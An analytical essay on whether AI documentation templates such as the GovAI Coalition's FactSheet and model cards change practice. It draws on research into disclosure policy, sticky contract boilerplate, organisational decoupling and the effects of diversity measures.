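# Template documents as carriers of AI safety norms

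## What template documents are and how to tell whether they change practice

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, or AI FactSheet, is a form that American cities, counties and state agencies send to companies that want to sell them AI products. Vendors write their answers in open text boxes. Some questions cover what the product does, its inputs and its outputs. Others bear more closely on safety. They cover how the company trained the system, on what data, and whether it obtained all of that data legally; which metrics it uses and how well the system currently does on them; what biases the system shows; and under what conditions it performs poorly and which errors it then makes. The form also covers whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias and accuracy, and whether the agency may see the study. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) count 23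 questions in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a study of how vendors fill in the form and what agencies do with it.

The form grew out of a purchasing problem in San José, California, where companies were hesitant to answer staff's questions about privacy and data use, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Other agencies had the same worry, and about 50 of them met in November 2023. In March 2024, the new coalition published the FactSheet, along with an open letter and a set of policy templates for any organisation to use.

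A template document has standard headings, questions or clauses and is written once for many organisations to fill in or sign. Much AI safety practice spreads in this form, but it is uncertain whether organisations that complete or sign a template also adopt the practice it describes.

Such documents come in four main kinds.

- **Documentation forms** describe a product. Researchers or a coalition draft the headings, the developer fills them in, and people deciding whether to use the product read the result. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a proposal for a standard description of the data that goes into machine learning, is an early example; the model card, a short standard document on a model's intended use, training, test results and limits, is the best known.
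- **Form policies** are rules that an organisation sets for itself. An industry body, a coalition or an early mover drafts the text, managers elsewhere adapt it and put their own organisation's name on it, and their staff read it, sometimes along with regulators and the public.
- **Contract terms** bind two parties. Lawyers for a government, a coalition or a large company draft the clauses, buyer and supplier sign them, and the closest readers are usually lawyers again, often after something has gone wrong.
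- **Procurement questionnaires** gather information before a purchase. A buyer or a group of buyers drafts the questions, the supplier answers, and the buyer's purchasing, technical and privacy staff read the answers.

One drafter can supply several of these. The GovAI Coalition offers a template AI policy, an incident response plan, the FactSheet and a vendor agreement, and invites policymakers to "borrow, edit, and adopt" them. It wanted contract language that every member agency could use, to give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues", in the words of a GovAI Coalition presentation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered the FactSheet and the standard clauses the two most important documents in the set for reforming how governments buy AI.

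These categories overlap. The FactSheet is a documentation form by content, but it becomes a procurement questionnaire when an agency sends it out during a purchase. It also has more than one audience. An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, carried a notice that answers would go into a vendor registry and might become public, so a vendor filling it in was writing for competitors and future customers as well as the agency.

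A safety norm is a shared expectation about what an organisation should do to keep its products from harming people. One such norm is that a vendor should test a system under realistic conditions before selling it. The FactSheet carries this norm because a vendor who has done no testing cannot give a good answer to its question about test data. But a company may test thoroughly without ever filling in a form, or fill one in with a paragraph about its commitment to quality and test nothing. Sociologists call the second case decoupling, meaning that an organisation formally adopts a rule while its daily work goes on unchanged. The number of completed forms therefore shows how many companies follow the norm only if the companies that fill in the form are the ones that test.

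### Four tests and a ceiling

Four tests separate the ways in which a template document can fail:

1. **Adoption:** does the organisation use the form?
2. **Completion:** has it filled in the parts that concern safety?
3. **Accuracy:** are the answers true?
4. **Use:** does anyone act on them?

The idea that disclosure works as a chain predates AI documentation. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) studied laws requiring companies to publish standardised information, such as calorie counts on menus. They found that effective policies follow an "action cycle" in which companies provide information, people use it in their choices, and the companies notice and respond. Many policies fail because one of these links is missing. The four tests divide the first link more finely, since an organisation can adopt a form but leave it blank or fill it with false information.

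Because the tests come in sequence, the losses multiply:

*share of organisations in which a reader's action changed something ≤ adoption × completion × accuracy × use*

Each rate covers only the organisations that passed the test before it. Completion is the share of adopters that filled in the safety parts, accuracy is the share of those whose answers are true, and use is the share of organisations with true answers where a reader acted on them. Multiplying the four rates therefore gives the share of organisations that pass all four tests. The share that changed their practice can be no higher, and may be lower because a reader can act without result. For example, a city might question a vendor about its error rate, get no reply, and buy the product anyway.

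Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of organisations adopt a form, 40% of adopters complete the safety parts, 70% of those answer truthfully, and readers act on 30% of the truthful answers. Out of 100 organisations, 90 adopt the form, 36 complete the safety parts, about 25 answer truthfully, and readers act on the answers of 7 or 8. A drafter could truthfully report 90% adoption even though the form had an effect through its readers in at most 8% of organisations. Raising adoption to 100% would barely change that figure, whereas doubling completion would double it.

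It is easy to forget what each rate is conditional on. If a survey finds that readers acted on 10% of all adopted forms, that figure already accounts for blank and false forms, so multiplying it by the completion and accuracy rates would count those losses twice. It also doesn't make sense to multiply a completion rate from one group of organisations by a usage rate from another, though this is tempting when each published study measures a single link.

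The formula also misses some of what readers do, because it counts only those who act on a true answer, and people act on other answers too. One vendor, asked under what conditions its product performs poorly, wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". As Kuehnert and colleagues point out, an agency can treat such an answer as a reason to ask more, and some good may come of that. A reader who trusts a false answer also acts on it, and is worse off as a result.

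### Effects through the author

The formula leaves out a larger effect, which is on the form's author. Filling in the form may lead the author to run a test or notice a gap, even if nobody reads the result. This requires only that someone try to answer the questions, whereas effects through the reader need all four tests to come out well. In the invented example, 36 organisations complete the safety parts. If doing so led a quarter of them to run a test they would otherwise have skipped, that would be 9 organisations, more than were reached through readers.

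There is decent evidence for such effects outside AI. In *Disclosure* (2014), Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman review cases in which companies changed their products even though customers hardly reacted to the published information. They call this the telltale heart effect, after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Most studies of calorie labels found little or no change in what customers ordered. But Namba and colleagues compared fast-food menus between 2005 and 2011 and found that chains in places that required calorie labels had added healthier main dishes. The average calorie content of their main dishes changed no differently from that of chains elsewhere, so the improvement may have been small. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public or the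 press had responded.

These companies were still reacting to readers, even if only imagined ones. Loewenstein and his co-authors suspect that sellers overestimate how closely people look at disclosures, and they ask whether the effect will last once sellers learn otherwise. The same worry applies to AI forms, because a vendor that has filled in a dozen questionnaires without getting a follow-up question has reason to think no one reads its answers closely.

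A template can also work without an audience, by using its headings to remind the author what to write about. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested this with 16 people who build models. All of them knew about model cards, and all had to repair and extend a poor one. Eight worked with a tool that kept the standard section headings on screen beside their code. Three of those eight wrote something about ethics, and none of the other eight did. The sample is so small that, even if the tool made no difference, all three would fall in the tool group by chance one time in ten. The tool also gave no advantage in correcting three false statements that the researchers had planted in the card, since nearly everyone in both groups fixed just one. The headings may have helped people fill in more of the card without helping them make it accurate.

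People can also learn from filling in a form without recording what they learned. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, had eight developers think aloud while they filled in model cards for an imagined loan or university admissions system. The developers raised many ethical problems aloud that they never wrote down. One said they had removed age from the model because using it was unfair, but the finished card still lists age among the variables, with no problem noted. Anyone scoring that card would conclude that the exercise had prompted no thought about age. However, nobody in the study was building a real system, so it shows that the developers reflected on ethical problems but not whether that reflection would have changed a product.

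The closest thing to a field trial comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions to each paper. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with the paper. Only the authors saw its comments, not the reviewers, so the comments could have an effect only if authors acted on them. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% said they would revise the paper or the checklist. In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to the assistant twice, and their written justifications were markedly longer the second time. Longer justifications can reflect more work or just more words, and Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes.

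### What kind of evidence bears on each test

Whether practice changed is the hardest thing to establish, and it requires a comparison over time. In 2019, for example, NeurIPS made authors complete a reproducibility checklist when they submitted a paper in May and again for the final version in October, so that the organisers could see which answers had changed. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) acknowledges that a changed answer might come from the reviewers' feedback or from the authors' own improvements. Before-and-after comparisons like this mix effects through the reader with effects through the author. They also pick up whatever else happened in between, which is why the menu study needed chains in places without labelling laws for comparison.

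To measure use, researchers can log page views or downloads, which can show that someone opened a document. Showing that someone acted on it takes purchase records, interviews or an experiment. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops from a sample of photographs, mostly of white men. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also received a datasheet describing the photographs. Seven of those 11 raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 who had no datasheet. Boyd wrote the datasheet for the study and acknowledged the skew in it, so the document was known to be complete and accurate, and the experiment tests only what readers do with a good datasheet. The groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and noticing a problem does not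 show that an engineer would act on it.

Checking accuracy requires an audit that compares the answer with the system, the test data or the company's records. Outsiders can seldom do this. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" on its FactSheet. None of the performance results that Kuehnert and colleagues found in completed FactSheets came from a publicly available dataset, so readers could not rerun the tests. The coalition reviews incoming forms mainly for completeness. Accuracy is therefore the factor most likely to be missing when someone fills in the formula, and it is easy to treat a missing factor as if it were 1.

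Completion is easier to study, because a researcher can score the text against a rubric. Kuehnert and her co-authors did this for 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale. Sixteen earned full marks on intended use, and 22 got the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, but 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number, so a check for empty boxes would have passed them. Each part of a form also needs its own score. When *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 model cards, over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while several categories that matter for safety appeared in fewer than half.

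Software can score far more documents, but in less depth. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) rated 97,940 records from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that on average they covered 19.51% of the expected model card fields. Automatic scoring can also be gamed. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could get better marks from the team's checklist assistant by having an AI rewrite their justifications, without changing the research.

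Anyone can measure adoption by counting, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67% of about two million models on Hugging Face, while *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found them for 498 of the 500 most downloaded. The site's design explains part of this adoption. Hugging Face displays each model's introductory file under the label "Model Card" and, as Bhat and colleagues note, does not check the file's content or structure when someone publishes a model.

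Adoption figures for the FactSheet vary widely depending on what is counted. The GovAI Coalition had over 850 member agencies by August 2025. Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors use the form, but their analysis covered 39 completed forms submitted to the coalition as of October 2025. Agencies may well hold others that they never submitted.

A low adoption count limits how widely a template can have changed practice. If 5% of organisations use a form, its readers can have changed practice in at most 5% of them. A high count only raises that limit, and the other three rates can still take any value. The adoption count is also the figure drafters have most reason to publish, because it is easy to collect and rises whenever another organisation copies the document, for whatever reason.

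## Why organisations copy standard documents

The best evidence on why organisations copy documents comes from finance, where lawyers base almost every bond contract on an earlier one and researchers can compare the wording. In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, Kahan and Klausner (1997) attribute this copying to two benefits that each company gets from adopting a widely used term.

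A standard term brings learning benefits from past use, because someone has already drafted it, lawyers know how it works, and a court may have ruled on it. It also brings network benefits if other companies keep using it, because courts will go on interpreting it and investors will recognise it without paying a lawyer to read it. AI forms can bring similar benefits. A vendor that has completed the FactSheet for one city can reuse its answers for the next, and a purchasing officer who has read ten FactSheets knows where to look for error rates.

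A company that writes its own term gives up both benefits and has to pay for the drafting. It therefore has reason to leave the standard only if

*A > L + N + D*

where *A* is the better term's own advantage, *L* and *N* are the learning and network benefits lost, and *D* is the cost of drafting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies use the same clause and that a better one would be worth $5,000 more to each of them. The standard clause gives each company $2,000 in learning benefits and $4,000 in network benefits, and drafting a replacement costs $1,000. A company that switches alone gains $5,000 but loses $7,000, leaving it $2,000 worse off. If all 100 switch together, they keep the network benefits, so each loses only $3,000 and ends up $2,000 better off. But because no company gains by switching alone, they all keep the standard clause.

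A joint move can start with only some of the 100 companies. If network benefits grow in proportion to the number of users, a company breaks even on switching once a quarter of the others have switched, and each further switch makes the next one more attractive. An industry body that can get 30 companies to switch together can therefore leave the other 70 to follow. If it also publishes a finished text, so that no company has to pay for drafting, the break-even point falls to an eighth.

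Kahan and Klausner tested their account on event-risk covenants, terms that companies commonly put into bond contracts in the late 1980s to protect lenders against events such as a takeover financed with debt. They found moderate to strong support for switching costs and for "learning or network" benefits. Which of these two benefits is involved matters in practice. Good guidance and training can ease the move to a better form if companies keep the old one because they know it, but someone has to organise the move if they keep it because everyone else uses it.

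### A clause that its drafters could not explain

The pari passu clause in government bonds is the hardest case for any theory of copying to explain. The Latin means "in equal step". In a typical version, the government promises that the bonds will rank equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. The promise is clearly useful in a company's bond, because creditors of equal rank share the proceeds in proportion to what they are owed if the company goes bankrupt. But nobody can liquidate a government, and by the 1990s leading lawyers had admitted in print that they did not know what the clause meant in government bonds.

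The clause turned out to matter in 2000. The hedge fund Elliott Associates had refused to join a restructuring of Peru's debt, and it persuaded a Brussels court that the clause barred Peru from paying the creditors who had accepted the deal unless it also paid Elliott its share. Peru settled. Most lawyers in the field thought the court had misread the clause, and drafters could have ruled out that reading by adding a few words to the next contract.

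Gulati and Scott (2012), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, checked more than a thousand government bond contracts to see whether lawyers had added those words. According to the book's abstract, drafters made no attempt to clarify the clause in over 90% of the contracts issued after the ruling. Gulati and Scott also asked the drafters why. The book's title comes from a lawyer who said that a junior associate enters the type of bond and issuer into the firm's software and has a contract in three and a half minutes. Legal Business' *Securities lawyers and sticky contracts* quotes a mid-level associate from the book, who admitted that lawyers "don't understand at all" most of the text they edit and circulate.

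*Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) draws on interviews with more than 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. About two dozen of the most senior told stories about the origin of the pari passu clause. In the most common story, the clause once stopped governments from promising particular tax revenues to favoured lenders. In the next most common, lawyers had copied it from corporate bonds by mistake. Weidemaier and his co-authors checked the stories against contracts from almost 200 years and found that none adequately explained the clause. They also found that the lawyers had underrated their own work. The lawyers often tailored their contracts rather than copying everything blindly, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for what they did with this clause.

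Gulati and Scott blame the economics of large law firms. In a passage that *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) quotes, they list a lack of investment in research, herd behaviour, a culture that gives no credit for unbillable work, and the separation of drafters from litigators. A firm that revised the wording also faced the embarrassment of explaining the change to clients whose older bonds still had the risky version. Gulati and Scott present this as a departure from earlier theories, but much of it fits the switching condition, because the law firm bears the drafting cost while its clients get the advantage, perhaps decades later.

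### How the revised clause spread

A second shock allowed a better test. In December 2011, a federal court in New York ruled that the clause in Argentina's bonds required the country to make proportionate payments to holdouts, the creditors who had refused its restructuring, whenever it paid those who had accepted. An appeals court upheld the ruling, and later pointed out that borrowers and lenders were free to draft the clause differently in future. Almost three years passed before meaningful revisions appeared. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017) reports that governments meanwhile issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected text.

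*Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) tracked the clause's wording in 691 bond offerings that 90 governments made under foreign law between June 2011 and December 2016. Some versions of the clause contained the words "in right of payment", to which the New York courts had attached weight. If governments had chosen their versions deliberately, those with these words in their clauses should have added language to restore the level of risk they had intended, and the rest should have left theirs unchanged. If the differences were accidents of copying, all of them should have moved to a single version.

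| Version of the clause | Risk from holdouts after the ruling | Share of offerings, 2011 | Share of offerings, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally | Low | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in right of payment | High | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Any wording, subject to the issuer's own mandatory law | Lowest | 47.2% | 21.5% |

They drifted to a single version, the oldest. In 12 instances, governments even dropped the exception for their own law, which had given them the strongest protection against holdouts.

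The timing resembles the numerical example. Up to September 2014, only three governments changed the core wording. Others kept the clause and added a note about it. Of those with the "in right of payment" version, 23.8% warned investors that a court might misread the clause and 19.1% set out their own understanding of it. In October 2014, three meetings brought together the leading lawyers, government debt managers and officials, and the core wording then began to change quickly. The same month, the board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, endorsed a clause that expressly rules out proportional payment. By October 2018, 86.9% of new international government bonds had such a clause, according to the IMF's *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019).

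So much happened in one month that it is hard to say what caused the change. Governments may simply have obeyed the IMF, which published reports on who had switched. Choi and his co-authors doubt this, because 22 of the 24 governments that moved away from a riskier starting point also took protective steps that the IMF had not asked for. They concede that the 12 governments that gave up protection could have been following the IMF if it wanted uniformity for its own sake. Two of the authors had organised one of the October meetings to study why nothing was changing, and they acknowledge that the meeting may have contributed to the change.

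The case also shows that the switching condition is incomplete. A clause that nobody understands offers few learning benefits, so under that condition it should have been easy to give up. In the early 2000s, the same market had taken about two and a half years to rewrite several pages of intricate rules on how creditors vote. Choi and his co-authors think the pari passu clause was harder to change precisely because its meaning was lost. With no record of what the old wording meant, a court might treat new wording as proof that the old had meant something else, and most governments had large debts outstanding under the old wording. Governments with no recent bonds had less to fear. Before October 2014, 13.5% of their offerings had the "in right of payment" wording, compared with 32.9% for governments with a recent borrowing history.

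Bernstein (2017) adds in *Black Hole Apparitions* that proposing a change to the usual terms is risky in any negotiation, because the proposer may seem to expect a dispute. The other side then asks for protection of its own, and the bargaining can spread until it endangers the deal. This would make contract clauses harder to change than model cards, which a developer can rewrite without anyone's consent. Bernstein also warns against drawing general lessons from one market, since others revise their forms faster. At the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, arbitrators publish reasoned decisions and flag unclear rules, and a committee then typically considers revising those rules.

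### Pressure, imitation and training

The economic account assumes that a copied text is useful to the organisation that copies it. Some of the bond lawyers described their terms as "talismans", which suggests another motive. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even as the people running them try to change them. They identified three pressures towards similarity.

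- **Coercion** comes from an organisation on which others depend, as when a vendor fills in the FactSheet because a city won't buy without it.
- **Imitation** is a response to uncertainty about goals or technology, as when a town with no AI specialists adopts the GovAI Coalition's template policy.
- **Professional training** gives people in different organisations the same habits, as when engineers who learned about model cards as students write them at work.

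AI is a likely field for imitation, since few buyers can judge the technology and people rarely agree on what a safe product is. The pressures to copy probably differ in how long their effects last. A coerced vendor can stop filling in the form when the city stops asking for it, whereas an engineer may take a habit from one employer to the next. But all these pressures produce the same paperwork, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting completed forms. Even in the bond market, where every contract is on file, researchers argued over whether governments were obeying the IMF or taking the chance to act together.

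### How a text travels

Copying through software takes the least effort, because the software supplies the text unless someone removes it. The law firm's contract generator and Hugging Face's "Model Card" label both work this way. Using a default requires no decision, so it reveals little about what the user thinks of the contents.

Law firms carry wording from one client to another. Nyarko (2019), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, examined half a million important contracts that American companies had reported to the financial regulator. Most had no clause specifying which court would hear a dispute, an omission he traces to the habits of outside counsel. Terms that lawyers negotiate can also carry over from earlier deals. Buccola and Hoffman, in *Precedent Terms*, argue that when nobody can put a price on a variation, the parties treat recent deals as the baseline and negotiate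 departures from it.

A large law firm can also spread a correction, because it can assure each client that others will make the change too. In the years before October 2014, governments whose lawyers came from one of the three busiest firms were about six times as likely as others to add a note on the pari passu clause. That link lost its statistical significance once Choi and his co-authors controlled for Latin American governments. Those governments have long shared a handful of New York firms, so the effect of the firms is hard to separate from the effect of the region.

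By publishing a standard text, an industry body can give everyone a reason to expect that others will use it. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, issued model pari passu and voting clauses for bonds under English and New York law, and the IMF found that governments generally followed their wording. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the International Architecture for Resolving Private Sector Sovereign Debt* (2025) reports that uptake of the voting clauses remains very high under those two bodies of law, but not under others. Adoption seems to have extended about as far as the legal community for which the association wrote the clauses.

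Large buyers can set terms alone. The tractor maker John Deere, one of Bernstein's examples, posts its quality manual and standard purchase terms online, so suppliers know what it expects before they bid. A single city has far less bargaining power with an AI vendor, which is one reason for cities to make joint demands through a coalition or copy a text with official backing, such as the European model clauses for public buyers of AI.

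When a law prescribes a standard form, everyone it covers must use that form, and others sometimes adopt it too. Euro area governments must by law use a particular voting clause in their bonds. The IMF's *Second Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2017) found that Poland and Macedonia, which are outside the euro area, used it as well. A legal requirement can also hold back improvement. The euro clause lacks an option, favoured by the IMF, that lets creditors holding different bonds decide on a restructuring in a single vote, and the governments bound by the law could not simply switch to the newer text.

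### What happens to the wording

People who reuse a contract term often enough stop asking what it is for. They still make small edits to suit each deal, and the next drafter copies those edits too. Choi and his co-authors believe the different versions of the pari passu clause arose this way. The New York court nevertheless treated the wording as deliberate, as courts usually do with contracts between sophisticated parties, and the result affected a multitrillion-dollar market.

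Expensive lawyers do not guarantee against such errors. *Contractual Howlers* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2023) found many troublesome gaps and glitches in the contracts for Russian bonds outstanding in 2022. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes harmful additions to standard forms that go unnoticed until one side uses them as leverage in a dispute. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a reader may spot an odd phrase but nothing on the page points to a missing clause on courts. Similarly, if the drafter of an AI questionnaire does not think to include a question about safety testing, organisations that copy the questionnaire will omit it too.

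Even after everyone agrees on better wording, the old text stays in documents already signed or filled in. About 88% of the international government bonds issued between October 2014 and October 2018 had the improved voting clauses, but only 39% of all bonds outstanding did. Governments that sold more of an existing bond generally kept its old terms, so that the new units would be interchangeable with the old. They could have replaced the old terms sooner by buying back or exchanging their bonds, but at the end of 2016 the IMF knew of no government that had done so. Of the bonds still without the improved clauses in October 2018, about 31% had more than ten years left to run.

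## Why adopting a document can leave practice unchanged

An organisation can copy a document and go on working as before. The usual explanation is that an outsider, such as a regulator or customer, wants evidence that the organisation behaves responsibly, and a contract or the organisation's reputation depends on providing it. Writing a document takes much less effort than changing how people work, and the outsider can see only the document.

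Take an AI vendor that would have to spend $50,000 on tests to answer a city's questionnaire properly. The tests would be worth $10,000 to the vendor anyway, because they would catch faults before customers did. If the city found out that the vendor had described tests it never ran, the vendor would lose $400,000 in business. Skipping the tests pays if

*W − V > q × P*

where *W* is the cost of the work, *V* is its value to the vendor, *q* is the chance of discovery and *P* is the loss that follows. With these invented figures, skipping the tests pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 10%. The cost of filling in the questionnaire drops out, since the vendor bears it either way.

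### Two kinds of decoupling

Few organisations make this calculation openly, and Meyer and Rowan, the sociologists who first described decoupling, did not think it required dishonesty. Most theories treated formal rules and departments as tools for coordinating work, yet researchers kept finding organisations whose staff broke the rules and whose decisions were not carried out. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they explained this by arguing that organisations adopt the structures society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, even if the work gets no better.

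General rules often suit particular cases badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would get less done, and measuring its compliance would publicise its failures. It therefore lets its work diverge from the rules. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

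Everyone involved assumes the others are acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan maintain that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff often make things work informally, sometimes by breaking the formal rules. Practice can therefore be better or worse than the paperwork suggests, and organisations with nearly identical policies can work very differently.

Decoupling is easier where outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder for them to judge a high school graduate's education. AI products fall somewhere in between. A buyer can check how accurately a system transcribes speech, but can't as easily check how it will behave in rare circumstances. Meyer and Rowan point out that a product's place on this scale can change. American schools became harder to judge when they moved from specific training to loosely defined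 services. Better safety tests could make AI products easier to judge.

Decoupling can also arise without anyone planning it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When they responded locally, without coordination across the firm, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. In an AI company, for example, lawyers might publish a promise to review every release without the engineers hearing of it.

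A company can also do everything its policy requires without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the concept of decoupling should cover this case too. They call it means–ends decoupling, in which people follow a rule that does little for its purpose, to distinguish it from the policy–practice decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which people don't follow the rule. For example, a developer's model card might be complete and accurate, with every listed test run and honestly reported, even though none of the tests predicts the harms that worry the card's readers.

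Bromley and Powell connect the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to follow their own policies. This may replace one kind of decoupling with the other, because an inspector can confirm that a test took place far more easily than that it was the right test.

### When courts accept the paperwork

Sometimes an audience that could examine the practice accepts the document instead. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes banned discrimination at work but didn't require employers to set up any particular policy or office. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance departments, which their lawyers assured them would offer protection in court. As these structures became common, judges began to treat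 them as evidence of compliance. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help determine what counts as obeying it.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found that judges deferred to employers' structures more often as those structures spread. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then asked whether this deference was linked to who won. They used 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, coded by trained law students. An opinion counted as deferential if the judge treated a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it was adequate.

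In one New York case, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's policy required her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and contained no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with the reporting requirement but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way, even after Krieger and colleagues accounted for the judge's politics, the plaintiff's characteristics and the type of claim. The link was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. A judge who already favoured the employer on other grounds might cite its policy as one more reason, so the link does not prove that deference decided the cases. But if courts reward employers for having a policy, employers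 have less incentive to do the work behind it. In the vendor's calculation, *P* falls because the document offers some protection even after things go wrong.

### Promises that pull practice along

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article about Edelman's book *Working Law*, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) offer one answer in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, which is about how companies discuss social responsibility. They argue that a gap between a company's words and actions is not necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement. They reject the usual contrast between superficial talk and real action because talking about what a company should be can help change it.

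There is a good case for publishing a policy before a company can fully follow it. Companies often have to announce a goal before they know how to meet it, and if they published only what they had already achieved, their documents would never set a standard above current practice. Once the policy is published, an engineer who wants to delay a release for more testing can point to a commitment that the chief executive has signed, and a manager who wants to skip the test has to explain why the policy doesn't apply. Journalists, customers and campaigners can also accuse the company of hypocrisy if it falls short of a standard it chose for itself.

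In the inequality, a written commitment can raise both the chance of discovery and the loss that follows, because people know what to look for and breaking a promise looks worse than never having made one. It can also raise *V* if staff come to believe in the goal.

Jonathan Leonard's research on affirmative action gives this argument some support. Leonard studied 3,091 federal contractors with written plans for recruiting women and black workers. Almost none met their own targets, which *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) calls "wildly optimistic", but employers who set higher targets changed more. Anyone who checked only whether companies met their targets would have judged the plans a failure. However, employers who already intended to hire more widely may have set higher targets, in which case some of the change would have happened anyway.

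### Which diversity measures changed workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied which widely copied diversity measures worked in 708 private American workplaces. They used annual reports to the federal government for the race and sex of managers from 1971 to 2002, and interviews with personnel managers for when each workplace had adopted any of seven measures. They compared each workplace with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on stable differences between employers. They also controlled for changes such as growth, lawsuits and the make-up of the local workforce.

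The table shows the average share of managers from each group when employers adopted a measure, then the estimated share with the measure in place. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | 13.2% → 14.2% | – | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity training | 39% | – | 1.7% → 1.6% | – |
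| Diversity committee | 19% | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Networking programme | 19% | 19.3% → 20.6% | – | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | 16.0% → 16.8% | – | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Mentoring programme | 11% | – | 1.7% → 2.1% | – |

Twice as many workplaces had diversity training as had committees, but only the committees were followed by gains, which reached all three groups. Among workplaces that trained their managers, 70% made the training compulsory, and nearly all of the programmes involved live instructors. This looks more like means–ends decoupling, in which a policy is carried out but doesn't achieve its goal, than a policy left on paper.

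Kalev and colleagues attribute the better results of plans, committees and dedicated staff to the fact that each makes a particular person or group responsible for progress. The affirmative action plan is the closest of the seven to a template document. From 1971, federal rules required contractors to analyse their workforce every year and set goals with a timetable, and called for a staff member with enough authority to carry out the plan. A company that copied the goals but put nobody in charge of them would have had the same document without the part that seems to matter most.

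Employers that took on a federal contract, and with it the duty to follow affirmative action rules, did not see more women or black people in management as a direct result. Government compliance reviews did have an effect. About a third of the contractors had one, and afterwards the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8%, as did the odds that a manager was a black man. The odds for black women showed no clear change.

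The same measure could also have different effects in different settings. Diversity training was followed by a fall of about 9% in the odds for white women at employers without federal contracts, and by a rise of about 11% at federal contractors. Kalev and colleagues suspect that legal requirements led contractors to put someone in charge of compliance.

The measures were not assigned at random, so the results could be misleading if, for example, a new chief executive both created a committee and promoted more women. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of change two or three years before adoption, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each measure. Neither check altered the findings much. They also tested whether the measures worked better for early adopters, who might be more sincere than the companies that copy them later, and found that they did not.

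### When companies that promised to police themselves did so

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked which of those that committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and also when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

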